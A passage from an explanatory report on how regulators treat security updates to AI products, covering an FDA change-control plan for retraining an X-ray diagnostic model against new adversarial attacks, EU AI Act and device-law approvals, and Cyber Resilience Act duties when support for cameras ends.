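| Replace the diagnostic model with a different design | Probably a new review | It could fail in ways the planned tests don't cover |
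| Let the software rule out disease without a radiologist | New review | The intended use has changed |

Because the vendor can't name attacks that don't exist yet, the plan could set out how staff will confirm a new attack, what data they will add, which parts of the model they will retrain and what results would stop the release. A promise to retrain against "any future attack" would probably be too vague, because the FDA expects specific changes that the vendor can test.

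Suppose the plan requires 95% confidence that the diagnostic model still detects at least 93% of collapsed lungs. If the retrained model detects 95% in the test, the vendor needs about 320 X-rays with a confirmed collapse to meet that requirement. It should collect the X-rays before an attack appears, and replace them from time to time so that repeated updates don't become tuned to the same test.

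Some security improvements would fail such a test. Accuracy on clean images fell with Dai and colleagues' penalty. If detection fell by the same amount, the software would miss about 17 more cases for every 1,000 patients with a collapsed lung. The vendor might then prefer to update the guard and leave the diagnostic model unchanged.

The plan could save months. The FDA aims to decide on many routine submissions within 90 days, excluding time spent waiting for the vendor's answers. With 2,000 devices in use, a 90-day delay adds 180,000 device-days of exposure.

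The same plan could help in the EU, since the AI Act treats foreseen changes differently from unforeseen ones. But if a change could affect the device's safety or performance, the vendor may also need approval under medical device law from its notified body, the organisation that assessed the device. FDA authorisation doesn't replace that approval.

### When support ends

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the vendor must tell buyers at the time of purchase the month and year when support will end. Where technically feasible, the device must also notify its user when that date arrives. If a vendor is about to close down and can no longer meet its duties, it must warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users.

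The duty to handle vulnerabilities then stops, but the reporting duty continues, according to Addleshaw Goddard. A vendor might therefore have to report that criminals are exploiting a flaw in an old camera, but not have to fix it. The last security updates remain available for years, which helps someone who resets a camera or buys a used one, but they protect only against attacks known when the vendor made them.

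The resulting exposure can be far larger than the exposure caused by a delay in building a fix. If an attack appears on the day support ends and 50,000 cameras remain in use for another three years, the added exposure is about 55 million device-days, compared with 2.0 million in the earlier example of 100,000 cameras and a fix released after ten days.

The act's introductory text suggests that vendors consider giving the source code to another company or releasing it to the public when support ends. The code may not be enough to maintain an adversarial defence, because the new maintainer would also need the model weights, the old attacks for testing, and a way to sign updates so that the cameras accept them. Publishing the weights would also help attackers, so a private transfer to another company is probably safer.

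The limits on changes also apply to whoever takes over. A company that substantially modifies the product becomes its manufacturer under the act, even if it had no part in the original design. An update that only reduces risk should not count as a substantial modification, but one that adds a feature might.

The vendor may also face claims for damage. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, can make a manufacturer liable without proof of fault, and a lack of security updates can make a product unsafe. Courts may have to decide how far a clearly announced end of support protects the vendor.

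A hospital may keep an imaging device long after its maker stops supporting it. The hospital can isolate the device from the wider network, accept images only from known scanners, and stop using the software to prioritise patients. The scanner could still take X-rays, and the radiologist would read them in the usual order.
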